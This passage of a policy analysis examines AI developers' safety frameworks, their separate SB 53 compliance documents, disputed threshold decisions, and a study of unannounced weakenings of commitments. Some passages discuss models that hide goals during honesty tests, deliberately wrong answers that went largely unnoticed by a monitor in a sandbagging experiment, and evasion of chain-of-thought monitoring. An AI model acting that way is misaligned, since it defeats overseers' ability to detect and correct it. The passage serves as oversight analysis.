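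Karnofsky was explaining why Anthropic had dropped its binding commitments, including the one to pause, so the account also defends that decision. But few companies would volunteer that their staff had a strong motive to misjudge danger, and the mechanism is plausible. The developer runs the test, interprets it and bears the consequences of an unfavourable result. It can bias the outcome without lying, by demanding slightly stronger evidence for an unfavourable conclusion than for a favourable one.

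GPT-5.3-Codex fits this pattern. OpenAI accepted the High label on incomplete evidence, and that label required safeguards against misuse that it had spent months building. A finding of long-range autonomy would have required safeguards it didn't yet have, and OpenAI resolved its doubts on that question by not making the finding. The same facts are also consistent with a sincere belief, supported by Irregular's tests, that the model couldn't stay on course through a long attack. Astra is a partial counterexample, because OpenAI announced that the model might be Critical before anyone outside the company had forced it to, and then accepted some of the consequences.

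An exact threshold gives a developer less room to bias its judgement, but it doesn't remove the pressure. xAI couldn't plausibly have claimed that 71.9% was less than half, so it released the model without mentioning the rule.

### How much discretion a developer needs

Developers defend loose thresholds mainly by arguing that nobody yet knows how to measure these dangers well. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) aims for "flexibility and durability", and Microsoft expects to revise it significantly as evaluation methods mature. OpenAI's three cybersecurity benchmarks are good evidence of the measurement problem. OpenAI regards high scores on all three as necessary but not sufficient for High capability, because the simulated networks lack active defenders and the clutter of a real company's systems. If OpenAI had committed in 2025 to a fixed score on those benchmarks, it might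 now be bound by a measure it knows to be wrong.

The MASK rule is an even better argument for discretion, because a model could satisfy it and still be dangerous. AI Lab Watch argues that MASK measures whether a model will lie when someone asks it to, which has little to do with whether it is secretly pursuing its own goals. A model hiding such goals might behave honestly throughout the test so that it would be deployed. The 50% limit was also very lenient, because a model that evades a question doesn't count as dishonest. Grok 2, an older model, lied on 63% of the questions, was honest on only 14%, and evaded or otherwise gave no clear answer on the rest. The score would also become less informative if a developer trained its models to do well on the test. Adding a few sentences of instructions cut Grok 4 Fast's rate by more than half, but surely didn't reduce the danger by the same amount.

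An exact rule based on a bad test can also block a harmless model. Grok Code Fast 1 was weaker than Grok 4 on every dangerous capability xAI measured, and xAI may have been right that it posed little risk. Its argument that the model is meant for coding is weaker, because a coding agent runs commands and reports what it has done, so its honesty is important. But xAI ran MASK without the tools a coding agent uses, so the 71.9% result is weak evidence of whether the model would misreport its work.

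xAI had good reasons to drop the MASK rule, but it should have replaced it with something checkable. The immaturity of the science can excuse some vagueness, such as a loose description of a capability or a test that the developer expects to replace. It doesn't explain why OpenAI's readers had to argue about whether a safeguard had one condition or two. OpenAI could have settled that in April 2025 by adding a few words to a table.

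Developers could keep most of their discretion and still be much easier to hold to account. They could promise to treat a condition as met when they have no reliable test for it, which would have decided the GPT-5.3-Codex case. They could publish any clarification before releasing a model that depends on it. They could also require the stronger safeguards for any model above an exact score, unless they publish their reasons for an exception. Under that rule, xAI could have released its coding model lawfully, but it would have had to name the threshold and defend the decision.

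None of this would help much if the developer remained the only judge of its own reasons. Gallagher draws a comparison with financial accounting, where companies make judgement calls but a nonprofit board writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees the board. AI has no such body, which could have told xAI that MASK was the wrong test and told OpenAI whether it had to provide the safeguards before GPT-5.3-Codex went on sale.

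## Separate frameworks written for the regulator

In February 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53 over GPT-5.3-Codex, and the two sides argued about the wording of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (Fortune, 2026). Three months later, OpenAI published a second document and named it as its framework under SB 53. Anthropic had done the same in December 2025, about two weeks before the law took effect. Each company now has a detailed voluntary framework and a separate compliance framework that it is legally required to follow.

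Having a separate framework for the regulator changes what the state can punish. SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes under the law, so breaking a promise in the voluntary document is probably no longer a violation in itself. A developer that falsely claimed to follow the voluntary document might still violate the law by making a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, but that is harder to prove than a skipped step.

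### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic has had a safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, since 2023. Its Frontier Compliance Framework of 19 December 2025 covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, and sabotage and loss of control (a model working against its developer or escaping its control). Anthropic said the new document would serve for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", while the Responsible Scaling Policy would describe what the company thinks best practice should be, even where that goes beyond the law or differs from it.

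In the same announcement, Anthropic praised SB 53 for ensuring that companies' commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later once models get more capable". It was referring to transparency practices, such as publishing a framework, which SB 53 does protect. The law gives much less protection to a promise that exists only in a voluntary policy. Two months later, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its commitment to pause development. It announced the change, but SB 53 probably did not require it to justify the change.

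The table compares how version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy and the compliance framework treat the theft of a model's weights. Version 2.2 was in force when Anthropic published the compliance framework. Most of the wording comes from passages that Zhu reproduces.

| | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 | Frontier Compliance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers action | A model at least as capable as one that needs a stricter security standard, "ASL-3" | A system of risk tiers |
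| If security isn't ready | Pause training until the standard is in place and Anthropic has established that it is sufficient; in the last resort, delete the weights | No binding safeguards for any tier, according to Gallagher |
| Checks on security | Plans for an audit, which Anthropic expects to include independent validation of its risk assessments, sampling of its controls, and tests by "industry-renowned" outside experts | Controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed" |

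The audit clause in the voluntary policy was fairly weak, since Anthropic promised only to "develop plans" and said what it expected them to include. But it named particular kinds of checks, so critics could have objected if one never happened. It is hard to see how Anthropic could breach the vaguer sentence in the compliance framework, short of doing no testing at all. Anthropic cut the audit clause from the voluntary policy in February 2026, leaving only the sentence in the compliance framework.

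Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, calls the compliance framework "significantly thinner" than the Responsible Scaling Policy. She argues that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the framework, because Anthropic designed it to be easy to comply with. The framework's text on security fits that description, though it can't show what Anthropic intended.

Readers can no longer follow how the compliance framework developed. Its changelog lists four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but Zhu found that Anthropic had withdrawn the first three from the portal where it hosts the document. The security sentence in the table comes from the fourth version, so a new reader can't check whether it matches the one in force alongside version 2.2. The withdrawal is probably lawful, because SB 53 requires a developer to publish each modified framework but doesn't clearly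 require it to keep the old ones up. It is still odd, because Anthropic published a marked-up copy showing every change for five of the last six revisions of its voluntary policy.

Anthropic promises, in almost the same words as the statute, to publish a changelog with justifications within 30 days of any material update. The justifications so far are short. In March 2026 it revised the risk tiers in all four areas "to better align with our evolving threat models and capability assessments", a reason that would fit nearly any revision. In July it changed the threshold for models that automate AI research in order to match version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Readers have to consult that policy, which has no legal force, to learn why the legal threshold changed.

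The July change to the compliance framework came 16 days after version 3.4 of the voluntary policy, and the March change came six days after version 3.0. Anthropic seems to settle its thresholds in the voluntary policy and then copy them into the compliance framework. This keeps the two documents consistent and suggests that somebody at the company treats the compliance framework as a description of real practice. The Risk Reports and the rules for having outsiders review them, which take up much of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), are voluntary commitments.

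### OpenAI's two documents

OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May. Microsoft has a separate safety framework with the same name. OpenAI wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages severe risks, and that the new document applies the relevant parts to specific legal obligations.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the company's entire framework under SB 53 in California, but in Europe it is only the public summary of a framework that the AI Office receives. This dual use may partly explain why the document is so brief. If so, Californians received a summary as the full legal text.

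On cyberattacks, the two OpenAI documents compare as follows:

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Middle level | "High": can automate attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws | "Tier 2": nearly the same words, with examples |
| Top level | "Critical": can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or carry out novel attacks from a general goal | "Tier 3": nearly the same words, with examples |
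| During development | At Critical, halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard | Development may continue if the remaining risk is "within acceptable levels" |
| Before release | Safeguards that meet the standard for that level | "Appropriate" safeguards; no release while the remaining risk is above acceptable levels |

OpenAI copied its thresholds into the legal document but left out what happens when a model crosses them. The safeguards section applies to every risk and does not distinguish a Tier 1 model from a Tier 3 one. The ban on releasing a model with unacceptable risk is a stronger commitment than SB 53 requires, but OpenAI decides what is acceptable. If OpenAI had trained GPT-5.3-Codex under this document, the February dispute could hardly have arisen, because the document doesn't list which safeguards are required at each tier.

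In other respects, the compliance framework is more demanding. The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The compliance framework uses California's much lower thresholds of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It also covers loss of control and harmful manipulation, which the Preparedness Framework does not track separately. OpenAI also commits to deciding every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating, and to treating a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do.

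The definitions of Critical and Tier 3 may soon diverge. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the Preparedness Framework. If OpenAI redefines Critical there, it will have to either publish a justification for changing Tier 3 as well or keep two different definitions of a danger it used to define the same way.

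### The missing risk tiers

On 14 September 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three more times. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that OpenAI had assigned no risk tier, in any of the four areas, to the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. The system cards did not mention the tiers, and OpenAI had instead assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework.

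OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it complied with SB 53, but did not explain why the tiers were missing. It repeated that the Preparedness Framework was its foundation and said the newer document explained how its practices "align with specific regulatory requirements".

The omission matters little for biological weapons and cyberattacks, two of the four areas, because their tiers closely match the Preparedness Framework's levels and readers can convert between them. OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity, which corresponds to Tier 3, and had announced the rating in *Path to Astra* (2026) two days before the release. A High rating in biology corresponds to Tier 2. OpenAI never wrote tiers for harmful manipulation. It called its approach "exploratory" and said that monitoring a released model was likely to work better than testing it beforehand.

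The Preparedness Framework has no equivalent level to convert for loss of control. It covers part of that risk through AI self-improvement, but a model could be poor at AI research and still evade its overseers. The compliance framework puts a model in Tier 2 if it matches an expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection, including "the capability to evade chain of thought monitoring". Chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, which monitors read for signs of trouble.

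InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that Astra's card recorded a substantial decline in how well monitors could follow the model's reasoning. In the sandbagging experiment, the monitor missed about nine in ten of Astra's deliberately wrong answers. This result is close to the wording of Tier 2 but doesn't settle whether Astra meets it, because Tier 2 refers to evading "a variety of evaluation methods" and this was one experiment in which the model was following instructions. A reader would want the card to give OpenAI's own view on that question.

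It is less clear whether the omission is illegal. According to Forlini, OpenAI will, under the framework, assign every new model a tier in each area and take different measures for each tier. The framework's wording is looser. OpenAI wrote that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and it promised to publish "details of these assessments" in system cards or other reports, but it did not say that these would include the tier.

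OpenAI still has a compliance problem over loss of control, because it also wrote that it currently estimates the severity and probability of that risk. If it didn't do so for Astra, it failed to follow its own framework. If it did, SB 53 required it to publish a summary of the assessment and its results by the day of release. Its best defence would be that the card already contains the summary under other headings, such as sandbagging and monitoring. A court might accept this, as the statute doesn't mention tiers. OpenAI may also have assigned tiers in the unpublished Model Reports it sends to the AI Office.

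Even if proven, three violations would cost OpenAI at most $3 million. Assigning the tier would not have obliged OpenAI to do anything in particular, because it had attached no safeguards to Tier 2, but it would have given outsiders a stated conclusion to contest.

Two weeks after the charge, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). OpenAI is working on a framework for this too. This third document will help outsiders only if the system cards apply it.

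### Developers with one framework

Unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, Google has not written a separate compliance document. A researcher at GovAI, an AI policy institute, "tentatively" welcomed this in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the company's latest framework. The researcher had argued earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI didn't need their separate documents.

In April 2026, when SB 53 was already in force, Google published version 3.1 of its framework and voluntarily made it stricter in several ways, which a company worried mainly about liability would not do. It raised the security standard for models that could help attackers, adding measures against insiders and well-funded criminals. It also introduced a lower set of thresholds for "significant" harm, so that some safeguards apply before a model reaches a critical level.

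Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still leaves the company a lot of discretion. Google may accept a security level below the recommended one if it judges the lower level adequate. When it weighs whether a dangerous model is safe enough to release, it may also consider what other public models can already do. Google reasons that its own release adds little risk if a competitor's model is similarly capable and has few safeguards. The argument has some force for a single release, but if every developer used it, the least careful company would set the standard for all of them. The GovAI reviewer also found the new governance section thin because it doesn't specify who can block a release.

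xAI is a harder case to classify. In its framework of December 2025, xAI (2025) printed the statute's definition of catastrophic risk in a footnote, and it hedged in places, listing the kinds of information it "may" publish. But it also kept its numerical limits, and until it dropped the one on dishonesty six months later, it had the most exact legally binding thresholds of any company described here.

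Meta also loosened its framework. Under the first version, it would not release a model it rated "high" risk. Under the second, it may release one if it has strong evidence that its safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate and will withstand attack. Meta stated the change plainly in its changelog. The new rule still specifies what a high rating leads to, which OpenAI's compliance framework does not.

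A smaller change at Microsoft shows the law's effect more clearly. Microsoft used to promise a discussion every six months of how its framework might need to improve. In February 2026 it changed that to every twelve months, and Zhu quotes its explanation: "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". SB 53 requires a review at least once a year, so Microsoft went from twice the legal minimum to the minimum.

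### Why keep two documents?

One explanation is that legal liability leads companies to write less detailed frameworks, as the argument about drift towards vagueness predicts. The other is that a legal minimum and a best-practice policy have different purposes, so it is sensible to keep them separate.

The case for separation is stronger than the critics allow. The law covers smaller harms than the Preparedness Framework does, and it defines the models it applies to by computing power, which OpenAI prefers not to rely on. The EU also wants developers to cover harmful manipulation, which OpenAI says it doesn't yet know how to test. Putting all of this in one document might make the company's own policy worse. It would also discourage ambitious commitments. If every promise to pause or delay could lead to a fine, a prudent lawyer would advise against making any, whereas a company with two documents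 can experiment in one of them.

If this were the whole explanation, the voluntary documents should contain demanding promises that the companies keep. There is some support for this at OpenAI, which paused some work on Astra in August partly because of its Preparedness Framework. But Anthropic removed the most demanding promise from its voluntary policy two months after the policy became free of legal risk in December 2025. Holden Karnofsky attributed that decision to commercial pressure, which a separate compliance framework doesn't relieve. Anthropic did add other measures the law doesn't require, including outside review of its Risk Reports in some circumstances.

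Separation also explains why there are two documents, but not why the legal one says so little about safeguards. METR's model framework, based on the EU's Code and SB 53, describes the mitigations for each tier. OpenAI could have copied its column of safeguards as easily as it copied its thresholds. The company has not said why it didn't. The most plausible reason is caution about liability, because a list of required safeguards, unlike a definition of a dangerous model, would commit OpenAI to something the Attorney General could enforce.

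Liability is a poor general explanation, though. Google strengthened a binding document, xAI kept its numbers for six months after declaring that it complied with SB 53, and Anthropic weakened a document that had no legal force. California's fines are so small that liability probably doesn't explain everything. Microsoft's change suggests a more mundane explanation, that companies treat the legal minimum as the normal amount of effort.

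The thin safeguards are harder to excuse because legislators had accepted the companies' voluntary frameworks as a model for the law, and two of the companies with the most developed frameworks then wrote separate ones for the regulator. An analysis by the California State Assembly called the bill "very light-touch". *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, found that the state bills that succeeded were the modest ones that mirrored industry practice.

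### Faults older than the laws

Many complaints about system cards concern documents that no disclosure law could have affected. The table separates what critics had already documented from what has happened since.

| Fault | Before SB 53 took effect | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Late cards | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 22 days; Grok 4, up to 42 | Google's main public releases on time; a disputed week for Deep Think |
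| Missing details of tests | No sample questions or full account of elicitation in three leading reports | OpenAI adds expert baselines and indicative scores; still no sample questions |
| Conclusions that don't follow from results | OpenAI's o3 in biology | OpenAI treats Astra as High after three of four tests exceed its marks |
| Released in breach of the developer's own rule | Grok Code Fast 1, plainly | GPT-5.3-Codex, disputed |
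| Exact thresholds removed | Google drops "2x" from its threshold for faster AI research | xAI drops its limit on dishonesty |
| A second, thinner framework | Anthropic, two weeks early | OpenAI |
| Promised risk tiers missing from cards | No tiers to assign | OpenAI, for three releases |

The first five faults can't be effects of SB 53, because they all appeared while disclosure was voluntary. Some companies may have been preparing for the law by autumn 2025. Google removed its "2x" in September, the month California's governor signed the bill, so that case is borderline. But nobody wrote the o3 report in April with SB 53 in mind. The frameworks were also weak. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published that December, gave no company higher than a C+ for its safety framework.

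The system cards have mostly improved since the law took effect, which is the opposite of what the drift argument predicts. They may have improved for other reasons, including press criticism and more dangerous models, and the sample is small because it covers only a few companies' best cards. The evidence on frameworks is less favourable. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) judged that five leading developers had published "fuller frameworks" with "weak teeth", which is a fair description of OpenAI's.

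This difference between cards and frameworks makes sense if the companies fear being held to promises more than publishing results. A high score on a virology test does little to embarrass a company and can even advertise the model, but a promise to stop training could delay its work by months. SB 53 penalizes broken promises and requires only a summary of the results, so lawyers have a reason to edit the framework and little reason to change the tables of scores.

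The last two faults in the table are the only new ones, and the only ones that depend on SB 53 and the EU's Code. Without those, there would be no compliance frameworks, and system cards would have no tiers to leave out. OpenAI could add the missing tiers to its next system card in four lines, one for each area of risk, with a sentence of reasons after each.

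## Changes to safety commitments that go unannounced

A developer can avoid breaking an inconvenient safety commitment by rewriting it first. Outsiders check a company's conduct against its published framework, so they will find no violation if the company has already changed the commitment. California's Attorney General has the same problem, because SB 53 binds a company only to the framework it currently publishes. The law requires companies to justify material changes, but people can't challenge a justification if they haven't noticed the change.

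A silent revision is a material change to a commitment that the developer does not identify in its own account of the revision. Anyone with both versions can compare them, but few people read a long policy twice, and someone has to have kept the old version. To measure how common silent revisions are, Zhu took 14 documents from the Internet Archive, but never obtained the three compliance frameworks that Anthropic had withdrawn. The Midas Project runs a tracker, Watchtower, to catch such edits.

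### Redlines, changelogs and announcements

Seven of the twelve developers with frameworks have published at least two numbered or dated versions, which makes 19 revisions. Zhu sorts them by how the developer told readers about the changes:

- a redline, meaning a marked-up copy that shows every insertion and deletion (five revisions, all Anthropic's)
- an itemised changelog, which lists individual changes (six)
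- a narrative announcement, usually a blog post that explains the revision in prose (four)
- nothing at all (four, all xAI's)

Companies' announcements of policy changes vary in how informative they are. In July 2026 Anthropic listed five changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy. One was to share unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees instead of all staff who have regular clearance. Readers can see exactly what changed and in which direction. By contrast, when Google dropped the "2x" from its threshold for faster AI research, it announced only that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

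A company can also describe the same revision differently in two places. Anthropic wrote on its web page that in March 2025 it had adopted a new commitment to reconsider its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. In the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), Anthropic wrote that in the same revision it had also "decided not to maintain" an older commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one. Someone who read only the web page would not have known that Anthropic had dropped the older commitment.

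### How Zhu counted silent revisions

Zhu traced 12 of the 19 revisions commitment by commitment. A commitment is any statement in which the company binds itself to a practice, in wording from "must" down to "may". The tracing produced 710 entries, including 173 commitments that appear only in the later version.

Zhu counts a change as material if it alters the commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who has to act, how strong the obligation is, what the company will disclose, or what follows from a result. Rewording at the same strength doesn't count. One developer's promise that a safety case "will be updated through red-teaming" became a statement that safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary", which is material because "may" is weaker than "will". If a commitment gets stronger in one respect and weaker in another, Zhu codes it as weakened.

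The next step is to read only what the developer published about the revision. A change is announced if a reader would learn that this commitment had changed in this direction. It is partially announced if the developer named the commitment, or the group it belongs to, without giving the direction or substance. Otherwise it is silent. If a revision contains *M* material changes, of which *S* are silent and *P* are partially announced, then:

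strict silent revision rate = (*S* + *P*) ÷ *M*

lenient silent revision rate = *S* ÷ *M*

The April 2026 update of Anthropic's policy from version 3.0 to 3.1 is small enough to work through. Of 61 commitments, 56 stayed the same, four became weaker and one was new, so *M* is 5. Anthropic published a redline that marks all five, and both rates are therefore zero. Suppose, though, that a reader had only the changelog and the entry on Anthropic's web page. These identify three of the changes, including a new definition of the threshold for AI that automates research. The other two are as follows:

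| Subject | Version 3.0 | Version 3.1 | What Anthropic wrote about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback on Risk Reports | "Separate internal reviewers" will provide it | Anthropic will "solicit" it internally, and may use it to improve the report | That the revision addresses "how we use internal feedback" |
| Which in-house models a Risk Report must cover | Those that pose significant risks beyond those of its public models | Those that pose significant risks beyond those of models in an earlier Risk Report | Nothing |

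The change to feedback is partially announced, so *P* is 1, and the change to coverage is silent, so *S* is 1. The strict rate is (1 + 1) ÷ 5, or 40%, and the lenient rate is 1 ÷ 5, or 20%.

Neither change is alarming. It is reasonable not to require a report on a powerful in-house model when an earlier report has covered a similar one. But version 3.0 would have required Anthropic to cover both if they were well ahead of anything the public could use. Anthropic described its remaining edits as minor changes for style or clarity, and that description doesn't fit this edit. In the policy, Anthropic also promises to "record the differences from the prior draft in the Change Log", and here it relied on the redline to do that.

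### What the study found

Developers published some account of eight of the twelve traced revisions. Those eight contain 392 material changes, of which 140 were announced, 134 partially announced and 118 silent. The share of changes that went unannounced is 64% (95% confidence interval 59% to 69%) on the strict measure, which includes partially announced changes, and 30% on the lenient measure, which includes only silent ones.

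| Revision | Account | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate | Existing commitments changed: share weakened or removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | Itemised | 79 | 56% | 15% | 82% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | Narrative | 86 | 67% | 31% | 93% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | Itemised | 42 | 57% | 24% | 94% |
| Google 2.0 to 3.0 | Narrative | 32 | 75% | 41% | 74% |
| Google 3.0 to 3.1 | Itemised | 27 | 48% | 11% | 38% |
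| Meta 1.1 to 2 | Itemised | 81 | 67% | 42% | 46% |
| Microsoft 1 to February 2026 | Itemised | 21 | 86% | 62% | 69% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | Narrative | 24 | 71% | 25% | 73% |
| xAI, four revisions | None | 88 | – | – | 65% |

Some of the unannounced changes matter. In its first framework, OpenAI promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" for model releases. The second version keeps only a discretionary clause about third-party evaluation, and OpenAI did not mention the change in any of its twelve changelog items. Meta went further in early 2025 by replacing its framework with an edited file under the same version number. The original covered models that would match or exceed the most advanced ones, while the edited file covers only those that would exceed them.

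Long explanations didn't help readers much. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 ran to more than 14,000 words and had a strict rate of 67%, while Google's description of its version 3.1 was 358 words long and had a strict rate of 48%. Itemised changelogs did slightly better than narrative announcements, at 61% against 70%, but with only eight revisions the difference could easily be due to chance.

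Zhu argues that listing more separate items helps, and compares Microsoft, which listed six items and had a strict rate of 86%, with OpenAI, which listed twelve and had a rate of 57%. But OpenAI also had twice as many changes to report, which weakens the comparison, since both companies listed one item for every 3.5 changes. Across all eight revisions, the number of items per change has almost no correlation with the strict rate (−0.13). The redline of version 3.1 is better evidence for detailed lists, because it marked two changes that Anthropic's prose did not clearly identify.

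Zhu's finding that 75% of changes weaken or remove a commitment will probably be the most quoted, but it covers only the 306 changes to existing commitments and excludes the 173 new ones. New commitments usually make a framework at least slightly stricter, and including them lowers the share to 48%. Meta's revision is the clearest case, with 57 additions and only 11 weakenings. The 75% figure shows that developers usually weaken or remove existing commitments when they change them, but not that frameworks as a whole are getting weaker.

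On the strict standard, 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings count as unannounced, and the gap runs in the same direction in seven of the eight revisions. On the lenient standard, the figures are 33% and 30%, so developers were about as likely to omit a strengthening altogether as a weakening. But they more often described weakenings in general terms, as Google did with "sharpened".

### How far to trust the numbers

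Zhu, the study's only author, wrote the rules for coding the changes and made the final decisions. No other person coded the changes independently. Anthropic's model Claude helped with the first round of coding, and the later checks also used Claude models. Some readers will worry that this biased the results in Anthropic's favour, since 165 of the 392 changes are the company's own, but its two strict rates are close to the average.

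The coders agreed well on what had changed but much less on whether the developer had announced it. On a sample of 50 commitments, two Claude models that hadn't taken part in the first round fell below the usual minimum standard of agreement with Zhu on that question. Most disagreements were about whether a change was fully or partially announced. The strict rate for the sample differed only modestly, at 52% and 55% using the two models' codes and 58% using Zhu's.

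The lenient rate is less stable than the strict rate. It fell from 53% in an earlier round of coding to 30% after Zhu re-examined every disputed entry and moved 80 of them from silent to partially announced. The strict rate, which counts both categories as silent, fell only from 67% to 64%. The gap between weakenings and strengthenings narrowed from 25 to 18 percentage points after the recoding.

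The result also depends on how finely one divides a framework. If a company loosens three related promises and mentions the subject once in general terms, Zhu counts three changes that it didn't fully announce. If one counts sections instead, and treats a section as announced when the developer announced any change in it, the strict rate is 49% and the lenient rate is 20%. The finer count suits someone who relies on a particular promise, such as a government tester who expects access to models, while the coarser count is fairer to a company that wants to tell the public roughly what it has done.

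Eight revisions by six companies are too few for fine comparisons between developers. Microsoft's 86%, for example, has a confidence interval of 65% to 95%. Nobody has measured other industries' safety policies or terms of service in the same way, so it isn't clear whether 64% is unusually bad. Still, under every method Zhu tried, readers relying on the developers' own accounts would have missed, or only vaguely understood, about half the changes or more.

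### A weakening that Anthropic announced

Anthropic openly abandoned its best-known promise in the largest revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.0 of February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 keeps a duty to delay in only two situations, both involving a model that could dramatically speed up AI research. One is when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The other is when every competitor that has one, or soon will, can make a strong case that it is safe, and Anthropic can't yet match them.

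Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement:

1. Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before they finished.
2. Governments had acted slowly, and American politics had turned against regulation.
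3. No company could meet the strictest requirements alone. RAND, a research institute, had called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

The underlying worry is that if Anthropic paused and others didn't, the least careful developers would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reported. Defining the higher safety levels so that compliance was easy would have weakened the policy much more quietly, but Anthropic said that although it could have done this, it would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

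Anthropic has replaced the old promise with a published roadmap of safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments, and a Risk Report every three to six months.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review for GovAI, first reacted negatively to the change and then came to view it more favorably. They see three options for a company that doubts it would keep its promise to pause. It could pause anyway and fall behind. It could keep the promise and use an escape clause later, which would tempt it to understate the extra risk from its own models. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and offer something else. They prefer the last option. They also point out that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard.

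They mainly worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have caused a scandal, but admitting in a Risk Report that the risk is too high probably won't. They also feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to do the same. Reviewers for the July 2026 AI Safety Index judged that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Anthropic's change can't have caused all of this, because OpenAI and Google had both allowed themselves in 2025 to take competitors' behaviour into account, though Meta changed its "high" risk rule six weeks after Anthropic's announcement.

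The review is persuasive about honesty but less useful to people who had relied on the promise. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people had relied on it when making important decisions. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled Anthropic employees saying that the policy was an explicit commitment and that outsiders should hold the company to it.

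Anthropic had already loosened that commitment in October 2024, far less openly. In version 1.0, it had committed to pause or delay whenever it could not keep up with its own safety procedures. Version 2.0 let it use interim measures instead, if they gave "the same level of assurance". It also let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards, while version 1.0 had allowed this only in an "extreme emergency". Anthropic mentioned neither change in the changelog, where it wrote that it was "maintaining our commitment" not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. It is understandable that people who were shocked in 2026 did not know how conditional the promise already was.

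Even the 2026 announcement was incomplete. Anthropic explained the end of the pause commitment at length, but it omitted 27 of the revision's 86 material changes and described another 31 only partially. For example, it did not mention dropping its promise to keep a list of other capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Williams and Freund noticed that Anthropic had also removed radiological and nuclear risks from the policy without explanation.

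Anthropic has still slowed down since dropping the promise. On 30 November 2026 it announced a six-week delay to its latest model to work on safeguards, and chief executive Dario Amodei said the delay could be longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). The delay is to training, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). But Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Anthropic chose to delay, and because it had already dropped the promise, outsiders would have had much less to complain about if it hadn't.

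### Requiring developers to list every change

Zhu proposes an enumeration duty, which would require a developer revising its framework to list each material change to a commitment and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment, in a form that readers can check against the text. SB 53 requires a justification, but it needn't list what changed, and a developer could arguably satisfy the EU's changelog rule with a line as general as "less prescriptive safeguards".

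Zhu adds that the strict rate was 60% for revisions completed before SB 53 took effect and 67% for those completed after. This is poor evidence that the law's duty has failed, because only five revisions came after, and the largest, Anthropic's version 3.0, was to a voluntary policy that SB 53 probably doesn't govern.

Software can compare two versions of a document in seconds, so developers needn't do it for the reader when the edit is light and the old version is still available. This doesn't work for a comprehensive rewrite like version 3.0, because the software would mark nearly every line. Zhu is also too generous in saying that a redline would satisfy the duty, since a redline marks a broken promise and a corrected comma in the same way. Readers of the version 3.1 redline still had to work out for themselves which way two of the five changes went.

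With a list, the developer would decide which changes were material and whether each one strengthened or weakened a commitment, so it could hide a weakening by calling it a clarification. But a false entry is easier to challenge than a missing one, and under SB 53 it might count as a misleading statement. A rewrite as large as version 3.0 would need 86 entries, which might take the people who had just drafted it a few days.

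Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* already keeps the original wording of each goal the company has completed or meaningfully changed, with the dates. The page shows that in February 2026 Anthropic set a goal for testing its defences against misuse, with a deadline of January 2027, and met it on 6 October. Readers can compare the result with the original goal without finding an old document. Anthropic could present each changed commitment in the same way, with the old wording beside the new.

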